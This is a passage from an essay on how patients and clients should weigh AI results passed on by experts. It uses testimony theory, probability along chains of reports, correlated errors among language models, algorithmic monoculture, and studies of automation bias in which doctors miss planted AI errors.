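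### Blood counts and verdicts

If experts may report blood counts without giving reasons but may not pass on bare verdicts, it matters which of the two an AI result resembles. Whether the AI is opaque does not settle this. Bird and Hills mention in passing that automated systems increasingly do the straightforward blood analyses. Few patients would mind if such a system used a neural network to count cells. A technician with a microscope can count the same cells again, and everyone agrees on what a cell count is.

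Unlike a count, Nancy's verdict required her to weigh several pieces of evidence, and another competent person might have weighed them differently. Her verdict also answers Derek's question, whereas a low red cell count leaves the doctor to work out the cause and decide what to do. The more of the expert's own job a result covers, the more it resembles Nancy's verdict and the more reason a client has to expect an explanation.

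A mammogram score is somewhere in between. It concerns a definite question, which a biopsy or the passage of time can answer, but nobody can check it by recounting, as they could a blood count. How close it comes to a blood count also depends on what the hospital does with difficult scans. Sarah can safely pass on results she has not checked because her laboratory recognizes hard samples and sends her the data. A hospital could copy this by letting software clear only the easiest mammograms and having radiologists read the rest. It would first have to check whether the scans the software treats as easy really are, for instance by having radiologists read some of them without seeing the scores.

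A recommendation to operate is unlike a blood count however the hospital organizes things, because it depends on what the patient cares about.

### What the patient loses

Funer's *The Deception of Certainty* (2022) gives the fullest account of why patients need reasons. London argues that opaque judgments are nothing new in medicine, since doctors often cannot say exactly how they reach theirs. Funer replies that a patient can at least question a doctor, judge whether the answers are coherent, and decide on that basis how much to trust the doctor.

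His example is vaccination in 2021. Patients who had read about rare but sometimes fatal side effects asked their doctors about them. Some were satisfied with the figures, but others wanted to know what the figures meant for them. To answer that, a doctor has to judge how closely the patient resembles the people in the studies. If she cannot tell whether an AI system has already allowed for the patient's unusual history, she cannot answer the patient's question.

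A doctor who relays an AI diagnosis cannot tell the patient why she thinks he has the disease, but she can still answer many other questions. In another of Bird and Hills's cases, a haematologist sees from a laboratory list that her partner has a serious form of anaemia. She decides to break the news herself, partly because she can answer questions about prognosis and treatment. A doctor relaying an AI diagnosis can often answer such questions too, because they concern the disease, not how anyone detected it.

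Patients also need reasons to fit a treatment to their own values. Funer argues that a doctor's expertise enables her to give advice, but that giving it is legitimate only if her reasoning is open to the patient. The philosophers Bjerring and Busch argue that once AI systems are more accurate and knowledgeable than doctors, doctors will have at least a presumptive duty to align their verdicts with the systems'. They expect this duty to conflict with patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient should share information and decide together, because a doctor has little to share if she cannot understand the recommendation she is obliged to follow.

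Suppose a system recommends surgery over monitoring for a man with early prostate cancer. If it ranks treatments by years of survival, and he would give up some chance of a longer life to avoid incontinence, he should discount its advice. He therefore needs to know what the system ranks treatments by, and its developers can often tell him that even if nobody can follow its calculations. The problem is harder when a system has learned from doctors' past decisions, because its rankings may reflect priorities that nobody wrote down.

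Reasons also give people a chance to notice mistakes. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* describes an invented but realistic case. A woman of 58 arrives at an emergency department feeling ill and slightly confused. An AI system rates her risk of sepsis as low, so senior doctors see other patients first, and within hours she is in septic shock. It turns out that she takes beta-blockers, which slow the heart, and that the system relied heavily on heart rate. Afterwards the clinicians cannot find out why it discounted her confusion, and the vendor refuses to disclose how the system works, which is secrecy rather than opacity. If someone had told her at the start that her normal heart rate was reassuring, she or a relative might have mentioned the tablets, even without medical training.

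According to the review *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, two doctors who disagree can explain their reasoning and may find each other's errors, but an algorithm can never adequately justify its reasoning. Funer calls a disagreement between a doctor and an opaque system a stalemate, because the doctor has no way to compare her reasons with the system's accuracy figure. He thinks that if she defers to the system, she is no longer an authority for her patient on that question.

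Funer would still let doctors use opaque AI for narrowly medical questions, subject to quality standards, but would demand more insight into the system the more a decision affects the patient's life. Others deny that explanations are necessary at all. One argument collected in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* is that accuracy is both necessary and sufficient for using AI responsibly. This argument has some force for a bare diagnosis, because a patient could sensibly prefer a system that is right more often to a doctor who explains herself better. It has much less force for choosing a treatment, where there may be no single right answer.

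### A conference that requires explanations

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, already requires authors to explain their work. Every paper submitted for its 2027 meeting must include a video in which an author does so. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the area. Authors may use AI if they disclose any substantial use, but STOC's *Call for Papers* makes them fully responsible for what they submit.

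STOC's *Author Video Instructions* asks for a 20 to 30 minute video on the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the technical difficulties. An author must appear on screen and give the talk personally, though AI may help with the slides. The talk should reflect the authors' own understanding. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits, and a paper with no video counts as withdrawn.

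All the proofs must be in the paper, so the video adds nothing to the evidence that a theorem is true. STOC would still require the video if software had checked every step. Like Lackey, the organizers want experts to offer more than true statements with good support. But their reasons are partly practical. They feared a flood of submissions, and STOC's public list now holds 1,665 papers, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. STOC is also a meeting where researchers learn from each other, and a speaker who cannot answer basic questions is little use there. A patient is not trying to learn oncology from her doctor, so she may need less of an explanation, though she has more to lose if the claim is wrong.

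The video is also an imperfect test of what Lackey cares about, because viewers can't question a recording. Matilda's ignorance came out when Derek asked her a question. An author who had studied an AI-written script for a few days might get through twenty minutes on camera and still be unable to answer the first question from an audience.

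## How errors and second opinions combine along a chain

A patient whose doctor cannot explain a result can still ask how likely it is to be true. The answer depends on how often the AI system is wrong, how often her doctor corrects its errors or adds new ones, and how often a second doctor repeats the same errors. Each view of the expert's reliance on AI rests on assumptions about these rates, and school algebra is enough to check most of them.

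### Passing a result on

Suppose an AI system answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows cancer. A radiologist reports the answer without looking at the scan, and a secretary picks the matching letter. The system's answer is true with probability *p*, and the radiologist and the secretary each have the same probability of correctly passing on what they received.

With only two possible answers, mistakes can cancel out. If the system wrongly finds cancer and the secretary then picks the wrong letter, the patient gets the right result by accident. So if a report is true with probability *y*, the next report in the chain is true with probability *py* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *y*). Subtracting ½ and rearranging gives (2*p* − 1)(*y* − ½), which means that each link multiplies the report's lead over a coin toss by 2*p* − 1. The truth itself has a lead of ½, so after *n* links the report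 is true with probability

½(1 + (2*p* − 1)^*n*).

For three links that are each right 95% of the time, this is ½(1 + 0.9³), or about 0.86.

In 1699 the English bishop George Hooper published a calculation that distinguished people who pass a story from one to the next from people who all vouch for it at once. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the general formula in *On the Probability of Testimonies*, a chapter of his major work on probability. He imagined someone drawing a numbered ticket from an urn and a chain of witnesses passing on the number. With two tickets in the urn, his formula is the one above. With a very large number of tickets, mistakes almost never cancel, so the chance that the last report is true is the witnesses' probabilities of being right multiplied together. His *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* considers twenty witnesses who are each right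 nine times in ten, which leaves a probability of less than 1/8. On a yes-or-no question, the last report from the same twenty witnesses would be right barely more than half the time.

Laplace also showed that as a chain of reports grows longer, the probability that the claim is true falls towards what it was before anyone said anything. A report that has passed through too many unreliable people therefore gives the hearer no information, but it does not mislead her. He thought that monuments and printing could slow this decline but never entirely prevent it.

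Modern records greatly slow the loss of accuracy along a chain. If the system is right 95% of the time and the radiologist and secretary each pass on its answer correctly 99.9% of the time, the letter is right about 94.8% of the time. The length of the chain hardly matters here because nearly all the risk comes from the system. The calculation assumes that mistakes at different links are independent and that people turn a yes into a no as often as the reverse. It also leaves out any information the patient loses when a score of 4 out of 100 becomes "no sign of cancer".

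### When a doctor's review makes results better

Most hospitals would say that their radiologists review the AI's answers and don't merely pass them on. Let *a* be the probability that the system is right. The radiologist corrects a share *d* of its errors, but also wrongly overrules a share *f* of its correct answers. The final report is then right with probability

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*.

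This is higher than *a* only if the errors she corrects, (1 − *a*)*d*, outnumber the correct answers she spoils, *af*. Review therefore improves accuracy only if *d*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*).

Suppose the system is right in 950 cases out of 1,000, and the radiologist corrects 40% of its errors, or 20 cases. If she also overrules 2% of its correct answers, she spoils 19, and the final accuracy is 95.1%, almost exactly what the system achieves alone. If she overrules 5% of them, she spoils between 47 and 48, and accuracy falls to 92.25%. Even a low rate of wrongly overruling the system can outweigh her corrections, because it gives nineteen times as many right answers as wrong ones.

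The condition gets harder to meet as the system improves:

| System's accuracy | *d*/*f* must exceed | Highest *f* at which correcting 40% of errors still breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 10% |
| 90% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% |

If a system is right 99% of the time, a radiologist who overrules more than about 1% of its correct answers will make the results worse, even if she catches every one of its errors. The errors that remain in a better system are probably also harder to spot, since developers tend to find the obvious ones first, so *d* may fall just as the required ratio rises. A radiologist who corrects 40% of errors and overrules 2% of correct answers would lower the system's accuracy from 99% to 97.4%. That is still better for her patients than the 95.1% they got before, but worse than if she left the system's answers alone.

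A hospital can test the condition without measuring *d* and *f* separately, by following up only the cases in which its doctors changed the system's answer and counting how many of the changes were correct. As in the example of the 100 women, overruling the system reduces errors only if more than half of the radiologist's reversals are right. If she wrongly overrules 5% of the system's correct answers, only about 30% of her reversals are right.

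The reasoning so far treats every mistake as equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine. Suppose the radiologist reviews only low scores, which are right 99% of the time, and people agree that missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. Correcting one missed cancer then makes up for 20 unnecessary recalls, and the required ratio drops from 99 to about 5. A radiologist who catches 40% of the missed cancers can recall up to 8% of the healthy women and still do more good than harm. Whether her review is worthwhile therefore depends on her skill and on the kind of value judgment Wilholt described.

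The calculation also assumes she reviews every scan in the same way. She may do much better if she concentrates on the cases where the system is likely to be wrong. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 scans get scores near the middle of the scale, and the system is right about 70 of these and 880 of the other 900. A radiologist who catches 40% of errors and overrules 5% of correct answers lowers the total number right if she reviews all 1,000. If she reviews only the 100 uncertain scans, with the same skill, she corrects 12 errors and wrongly overrules three or four correct answers, so the total rises from 950 to about 958. This works only if the system is in fact wrong more often on the scans it scores near the middle.

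Someone who sees the AI as an authority can use the table to argue that doctors should overrule a good system only when they have information it lacks, because that is when *d*/*f* is likely to be high. Someone who thinks a person must answer for each result can still want a doctor to review it, but cannot assume that the review makes it more accurate. That depends on the values of *d* and *f* for real doctors, which we can learn only from experiments.

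### Second opinions from the same source

A patient who doubts a result can also ask another doctor. Suppose 10% of patients like her have a certain disease, and an AI system reports a finding in 90% of patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. Of 1,000 such patients, 100 have the disease and 900 don't, so the system reports the finding in 90 patients from each group. If her doctor passes on the finding, she therefore has a 50% chance of having the disease.

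A second doctor then reports the same finding. If he reached it independently and is as accurate as the system, he will report it in 81 of the 90 patients with the disease and 9 of the 90 without, so her chance of having the disease rises to 90%. But if he put the same scan through the same system, he was bound to report what the first doctor did, and her chance is still 50%.

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) made this point about experts in general. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers who repeat the guru's opinion add no further support for it, even though each is as reliable as the guru. Similarly, hearing a rumour from four people is no better than hearing it from one if all four got it from the same source.

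His argument uses Bayes's rule. Once a hearer has taken account of expert X's belief in a claim, learning that expert Y agrees should multiply her odds on the claim by

(probability that Y agrees with X if the claim is true) ÷ (probability that Y agrees with X if it is false).

For a blind follower, both probabilities are 1, so the odds don't change. Someone who agrees with X four times in five, whether or not X is right, also adds nothing. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y adds something only if he is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false, for instance because he ran his own test or looked for flaws in X's reasons.

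Real doctors probably fall between the blind follower and the independent colleague. Suppose the second doctor copies the system in 70% of cases and judges for himself in the other 30%. If the patient has the disease, he agrees with the system's finding with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97. If she doesn't, he agrees with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73. Dividing 0.97 by 0.73 gives about 1.33, so his agreement raises her chance of having the disease only from 50% to about 57%.

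If the second doctor disagrees, however, her chance falls to 10%, as it would if he never copied anyone. Copying makes his agreement nearly uninformative, but his disagreement is as informative as ever because he can disagree only when he has judged for himself. Copying also makes disagreement much rarer. An independent doctor would contradict a positive report half the time, while one who copies 70% of the time would do so only 15% of the time.

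### Whether followers can add anything

Several philosophers think Goldman went too far. Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argued that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his proof of it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, illustrate the objection with a weather forecaster. If several sensible people who know her record believe her forecast, a newcomer has more reason to believe it, even though none of them knows anything about the weather. They report Coady's remark that such people may be bad meteorologists but good judges of meteorologists.

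Coady uses the term meta-expertise for the ability to know which experts to believe, and his main example is climate change. He argues that even if most climate scientists took their view from a few colleagues, the size of the majority would still count as evidence, because climate scientists are well placed to know which colleagues to believe. In a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, Alexandra (2014) finds this argument persuasive.

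Coady's point carries over to AI, but only up to a limit. Suppose the patient thinks the system is equally likely to be as accurate as in the example above or to be worthless, reporting the finding in half of all patients whether they are ill or not. A positive report then raises her chance of having the disease from 10% to about 21%. Next she learns that doctors at another hospital, who choose their tools carefully, also rely on this system, and she becomes 90% sure that it is good. Her chance rises to 46%. So the other doctors' reliance is evidence for her, and Goldman was wrong if he meant that followers can never provide any. But however many hospitals adopt the system, her chance cannot rise above 50%, the figure for someone certain that the system is good, because their adoption gives her no further evidence about her scan.

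Jennifer Lackey objected to the principle in another way in 2013. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains her argument with a logic exam. You do not know the answer to a question, so you peek at the papers of three equally good students. Anna has one answer, while Beth and Chad have the other, but you saw Chad copy from Beth. Most people would say Chad's answer adds no evidence, but Lackey points out that this depends on how he copied. If he checked Beth's answer, or at least made sure she was good at logic before copying, his agreement adds some evidence. If he copied blindly, it adds none, but Lackey attributes this to his irrationality, since someone who would have copied any answer is not really the equal of the other two.

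Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is rational. Dawn tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, and millions of other people tell it by how the chickens strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and everyone has equally good evidence for the method they use. Dawn says that a certain chicken is female, and the millions say that it is male. An onlooker who knows all this, and knows that nobody ever misapplies either method, should think the two answers equally likely. The millions of answers count for no more than one would, because they all come from the same method, even though nobody is merely repeating what others say.

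The chicken case is the closer match for doctors who use AI. A conscientious doctor may have read the validation studies, confirmed that the system suits her patients and watched for signs of trouble, which is what Lackey asks of a responsible follower. But if she and a thousand equally conscientious colleagues all adopt the system's answer about a scan, the patient still has only one opinion on that scan. By Barnett's test, an opinion is completely dependent on another if someone who learned of one could have predicted the other with certainty. A patient who knew that both her doctors always follow the same system could predict the second opinion from the first.

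### How often different AI systems make the same mistakes

It helps if the second doctor uses a different system, but only to the extent that the two systems make different mistakes. Researchers have recently measured how often that happens, mostly with large language models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. On the first, which covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions with four options each, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen among the three wrong options at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. On the second, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions that mostly had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from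 the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

These results undermine a natural way of reasoning that Laplace also worked out. In his *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, two witnesses, one right nine times in ten and the other seven times in ten, both say that ticket number 2 was drawn from an urn of 100. The chance that they are wrong is only 1 in 2,080, because two people making separate mistakes would rarely name the same wrong number. If the urn holds only two tickets, the chance is 1 in 22. Agreement on a detailed answer is therefore much stronger evidence than agreement on a yes or no, provided, as Laplace added, that the witnesses have no secret agreement. Language models often give the same wrong answer without any such agreement, so when two models give a lawyer the same detailed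 answer, she cannot assume that they would be unlikely to match if they were wrong.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out how error rates and correlation combine. Suppose two systems judge claims that are in fact false, and wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of them. They will both accept the same false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

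where ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 if the errors are unrelated up to 1 if they coincide perfectly. With error rates of 10% and 5%, unrelated errors coincide on 0.5% of false claims. At worst, the more accurate system shares all its errors with the other one, and the figure is 5%. The accuracy of the two systems is the same in both cases, but a second opinion is ten times as likely to miss the mistake.

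Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with published weights on five sets of true and false statements. They compared the models' answers and what simple classifiers could read from the models' internal activity. The errors in the answers had an average correlation of about 0.25. At that correlation, two systems with error rates of 10% and 5% would both be wrong on about 2.1% of false claims, four times as many as if their errors were unrelated. In the worst case they found, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

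Choosing models from different families did little to reduce shared errors. In one comparison based on internal activity, it cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another, the share rose slightly. The models' own error rates made more difference, so a doctor choosing a second system should probably give accuracy priority over how much it differs from the first.

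Accuracy can vary greatly between models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on questions that legal experts had reviewed. On the multiple-choice questions, the best model got 90.5% right and the worst 57.7%. A lawyer who lets a weak model check a strong one may therefore overrule more right answers than wrong ones. When the models had to write out their answers, none scored above 0.45 for factual correctness on a scale from 0 to 1, so even the best would be a poor check on such questions.

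People can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues put opposite claims to each model separately, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models both accept both claims, they have certainly made the same mistake. But a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent, so this check misses its error.

Adding more models also helps less when their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, whereas unrelated errors would have produced less than one such item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, *k* models whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent votes, or about 2.2 for the nine judges. At that correlation, even an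 unlimited number of models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent votes.

The overlap may be larger still in forecasts, which matter most to investors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among human forecasters. By the same formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. If Kim and colleagues are right that better models share more of their errors, the great improvement in models since GPT-4o is no reason to expect more varied advice.

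These correlations show roughly what the patient in the earlier example would gain if her second doctor relied on a different system, equally accurate, that reported the same finding:

| Correlation between the two systems' errors | Her chance of having the disease |
|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated errors) | 90% |
| 0.25 (true-or-false claims, Gorbett and colleagues) | 74% |
| 0.39 (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) | 68% |
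| 0.77 (forecasts, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 55% |
| 1 (the same system twice) | 50% |

The measured correlations come from language models doing other tasks, so these percentages are not estimates for mammograms. The errors of two systems trained on scans from different hospitals might overlap less, or more. But a patient who treats two brands of software as two independent opinions is assuming the top row, and none of the measured correlations is close to it.

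### When many experts share one system

A shared error also affects people who never ask for a second opinion, because it reaches everyone whose expert uses the system. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on one algorithm, by analogy with farms that all plant the same crop. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) gives the example of banks that assess borrowers with the same algorithm, so if one bank rejects someone, they all do. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) raises the same worry about courts that share a tool for assessing risk or evaluating cases.

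The best-known result is by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarizes it as showing that people can end up worse off overall when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, even if it is better than every alternative each of them had. The mammogram example shows how this could happen. Suppose two hospitals can either share a system that misses 5% of cancers or use two different systems that each miss 10%, with unrelated errors. A woman who goes to only one hospital is better off with the shared system. A woman who goes to both, and acts if either finds something, has a 5% risk of a missed cancer with the shared system and a 1% risk with the two worse ones, though the two systems also give her a higher risk of a false alarm. If the two systems' errors had a correlation of 0.25, her risk of a missed cancer with them would be about 3%, and above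 a correlation of about 0.44 the shared system would be better for her too.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a philosophy paper that weighs the objections, also finds that several algorithms provide more information than one, as long as the single algorithm is only about as good as each of the others. When it is clearly better, the case for using several has to rest on numbers like those above.

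Variety among suppliers may not produce much variety in decisions either. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been weak candidates whom good rankings would also agree to reject, so these exclusions were not necessarily all errors. Kim and colleagues also mention the counterargument that applicants can do better on average when employers agree, because those who get several offers can choose among them.

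How long such agreement lasts seems to depend on the surrounding institutions. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* models a freight market in which AI agents choose carriers, and prices, capacities and ratings respond to their choices. The agents agree to an extreme degree on the first day, but whether they continue to agree depends on the market's rules, not on which models make the choices. Medicine also has feedback, such as biopsy results and cancers that appear between screenings, but it can take years to arrive.

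People can also easily mistake similar wording for a shared judgment. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) studied code from Kaggle, a data-science contest site, and found that AI assistants were making programmers' style and technical habits more alike while their overall approaches stayed diverse. It suggests that approaches are more likely to converge when people hand the problem-solving strategy itself to the AI. Two doctors' letters may therefore read almost identically because the same software drafted them, even though each doctor made her own diagnosis. If both doctors instead got the diagnosis from the software and wrote their own letters, the patient would have only one opinion, even though the letters would be quite different.

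## Whether experts catch the AI's errors: evidence from medicine

A patient whose doctor uses an AI system can go on trusting the doctor much as before if doctors catch most of the system's mistakes. Otherwise, she is in effect trusting the system. The most direct way to test whether doctors catch the mistakes is to give them AI advice that researchers know is wrong and count how many follow it. Automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without checking it or despite having evidence against it.

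### Faulty replies to patients' messages

Many US patients can write to their doctor through a portal, a secure website linked to their medical records. More than 100 health systems use AI to help doctors with these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The software typically drafts a reply, which the doctor can send, edit or delete.

In 2025 Biro and colleagues published a test of this arrangement in *npj Digital Medicine*. They recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area and gave them 18 patient messages in a simulated inbox, each with an AI draft of the reply. Four of the drafts contained a serious error:

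- One had a typo in the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One answered a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis by talking about stomach viruses. In this complication of diabetes, acids build up in the blood, and it can be fatal without prompt treatment.

The doctors could freely edit the drafts before "sending" them. According to a digest by Epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors (65% to 75%) missed each error. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average doctor missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and that only one doctor corrected all four. Only 35% to 45% of the doctors sent a given faulty draft unchanged, so some must have edited the draft and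 still left the error in. A patient therefore can't infer from a personal touch in a reply that her doctor checked the rest.

Only five of the 20 doctors dealt with the draft about the sick child. Suppose one of the other fifteen had been answering a real parent. She receives a calm, well-written reply under the name of the family's own doctor, and everything in it about stomach viruses may be true. She takes it to mean that she needn't worry, so she gives the child water and waits. She is acting reasonably, because she asked a qualified person who had her description of the symptoms. She also has no defeater, since nothing in the message suggests that software wrote it or that the doctor may only have skimmed it. She believes the message because of the doctor's training, but her belief that the child has a virus comes from the software, with little or no contribution from that training.

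A family doctor could have found all four errors by reading carefully, without knowing how the software composed its draft, so opacity was not the problem. Two of the errors were omissions, which are harder to notice. A doctor who checks the draft about stomach viruses for false statements may not find any. To see what is wrong with it, she has to read the parent's message first and decide what she would have said herself, which takes up much of the time the draft was supposed to save.

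Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less watchful. But all 20 doctors worked from drafts, so the experiment does not show how many would have missed the blood clot or the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies.

Doctors seem to be choosier with real patients. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies. In the hospitals that had adopted such software, staff used between 12% and 36% of the drafts. In one of these hospitals, they sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. This matters because, in another of the studies, cancer doctors judged that about 7% of GPT-4's draft replies to invented patients carried a risk of severe harm or death.

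But low use of AI drafts doesn't prove that doctors reject the right ones. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of drafts, but the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. Cases in which a doctor replaced the draft are better evidence. In one, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she constantly felt sick. The AI's draft said that the medication might require some adjustment in diet. Her doctor deleted this and asked whether she might be pregnant. This example comes from a study of 146,000 portal conversations, described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*. The article also reports that drafts by Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT often failed to ask such follow-up questions.

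### Wrong ratings on mammograms

The best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology is close to the mammogram example. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Beside each image was a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. In fact the researchers had chosen the ratings. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists gave the correct rating this often:

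| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. But the table compares radiologists' accuracy with correct and wrong suggestions, and doesn't show how accurate they were without any. Correct suggestions probably helped them, so the 60-point drop among the inexperienced includes both the loss of that help and the harm from wrong suggestions. Some wrong ratings would also make no difference to the patient, since a woman gets the same all-clear whether her radiologist rates her mammogram as normal or as showing something harmless.

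*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and diagnosis, describes a smaller study that did include readings without AI. Ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme in Britain interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. They apparently took the absence of a mark on the image as a reason to stop looking. The woman with the all-clear letter faces this risk. Sánchez treats the result only as a signal, since the study was small and its designers had deliberately included many AI errors.

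Doctors may be no better at resisting bad advice from people than from AI. Sánchez also reports an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. So a patient whose doctor consults a colleague runs the same kind of risk, but a doctor does this for only a few difficult cases, while software can give advice on every one.

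### Whether training or experience protects doctors

Teaching doctors about AI's weaknesses might make them harder to mislead. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial by Qazi and colleagues of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them, chosen at random, were offered its real recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors looked at the recommendations.

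Markers who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning. Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The correct diagnosis was put first in 90.5% of cases by doctors with error-free advice and in 76.1% by those with flawed advice.

Those averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the doctors with flawed advice did as well as the others on the three sound cases, they must have got about 62% right on the three flawed ones. By this rough estimate, the planted errors lowered their score on those cases by almost 30 points, but they still did much better than the doctors did with the faulty replies. One possible reason is that doctors in the trial had to make a diagnosis and could ask for the AI's opinion, whereas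 the portal gave doctors a finished reply to approve. We can't tell from this trial whether the training helped, because every doctor in it had taken the course.

Experience has protected readers from AI errors better in some recent studies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine readers look for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst, with and without commercial software. They chose scans on which the software had actually mistaken harmless vessels for aneurysms. Without the software, the three least experienced readers confidently dismissed these vessels in 19 of 30 readings and recommended nine follow-up scans. With it, they confidently dismissed the vessels in only seven readings and recommended 21 follow-up scans. The three most experienced readers confidently dismissed the vessels in 19 of 30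 readings both with and without the software.

The same software raised the share of real aneurysms that the beginners detected from 69% to 100%. A beginner who believed the software would therefore have served patients with aneurysms better but healthy patients worse.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found an even sharper contrast among 20 trainee radiologists. They read reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Junior trainees chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sound, but in only 45.3% when it was badly wrong. Senior trainees did almost as well with a wrong estimate (89.3%) as with a sound one (90.7%). They also noticed the errors, and their median confidence in the estimate fell from 5 out of 5 when it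 was sound to 1 when it was wrong, while the juniors' fell only from 4 to 3.

These senior trainees had four or five years of training, yet they resisted bad advice far better than the very experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues. The difference between the tasks probably explains this. The trainees read a written description of each breast, so anyone who understood the description could see that a wrong estimate contradicted it. Radiologists looking at a mammogram first have to notice the finding. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly reports that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to verify. Experience seems to help most when the evidence against the AI is obvious to a trained eye, and least when that evidence is a faint shadow on an image.

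Explanations from the software do not reliably help experts catch its errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed radiographers and students X-rays of arms and hands with a coloured overlay marking the areas that had most influenced an AI system. Participants then saw the system's diagnosis, which was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. The feedback generally improved their accuracy when the system was right but not when it was wrong, even though the overlay was supposed to help them tell the difference.

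### Planted errors and real ones

These experiments were all small, and none of the doctors was treating a real patient. The language models were also much weaker than those of late 2026. A newer model would be less likely to mistake ketoacidosis for a stomach virus, but its mistakes may be harder to spot.

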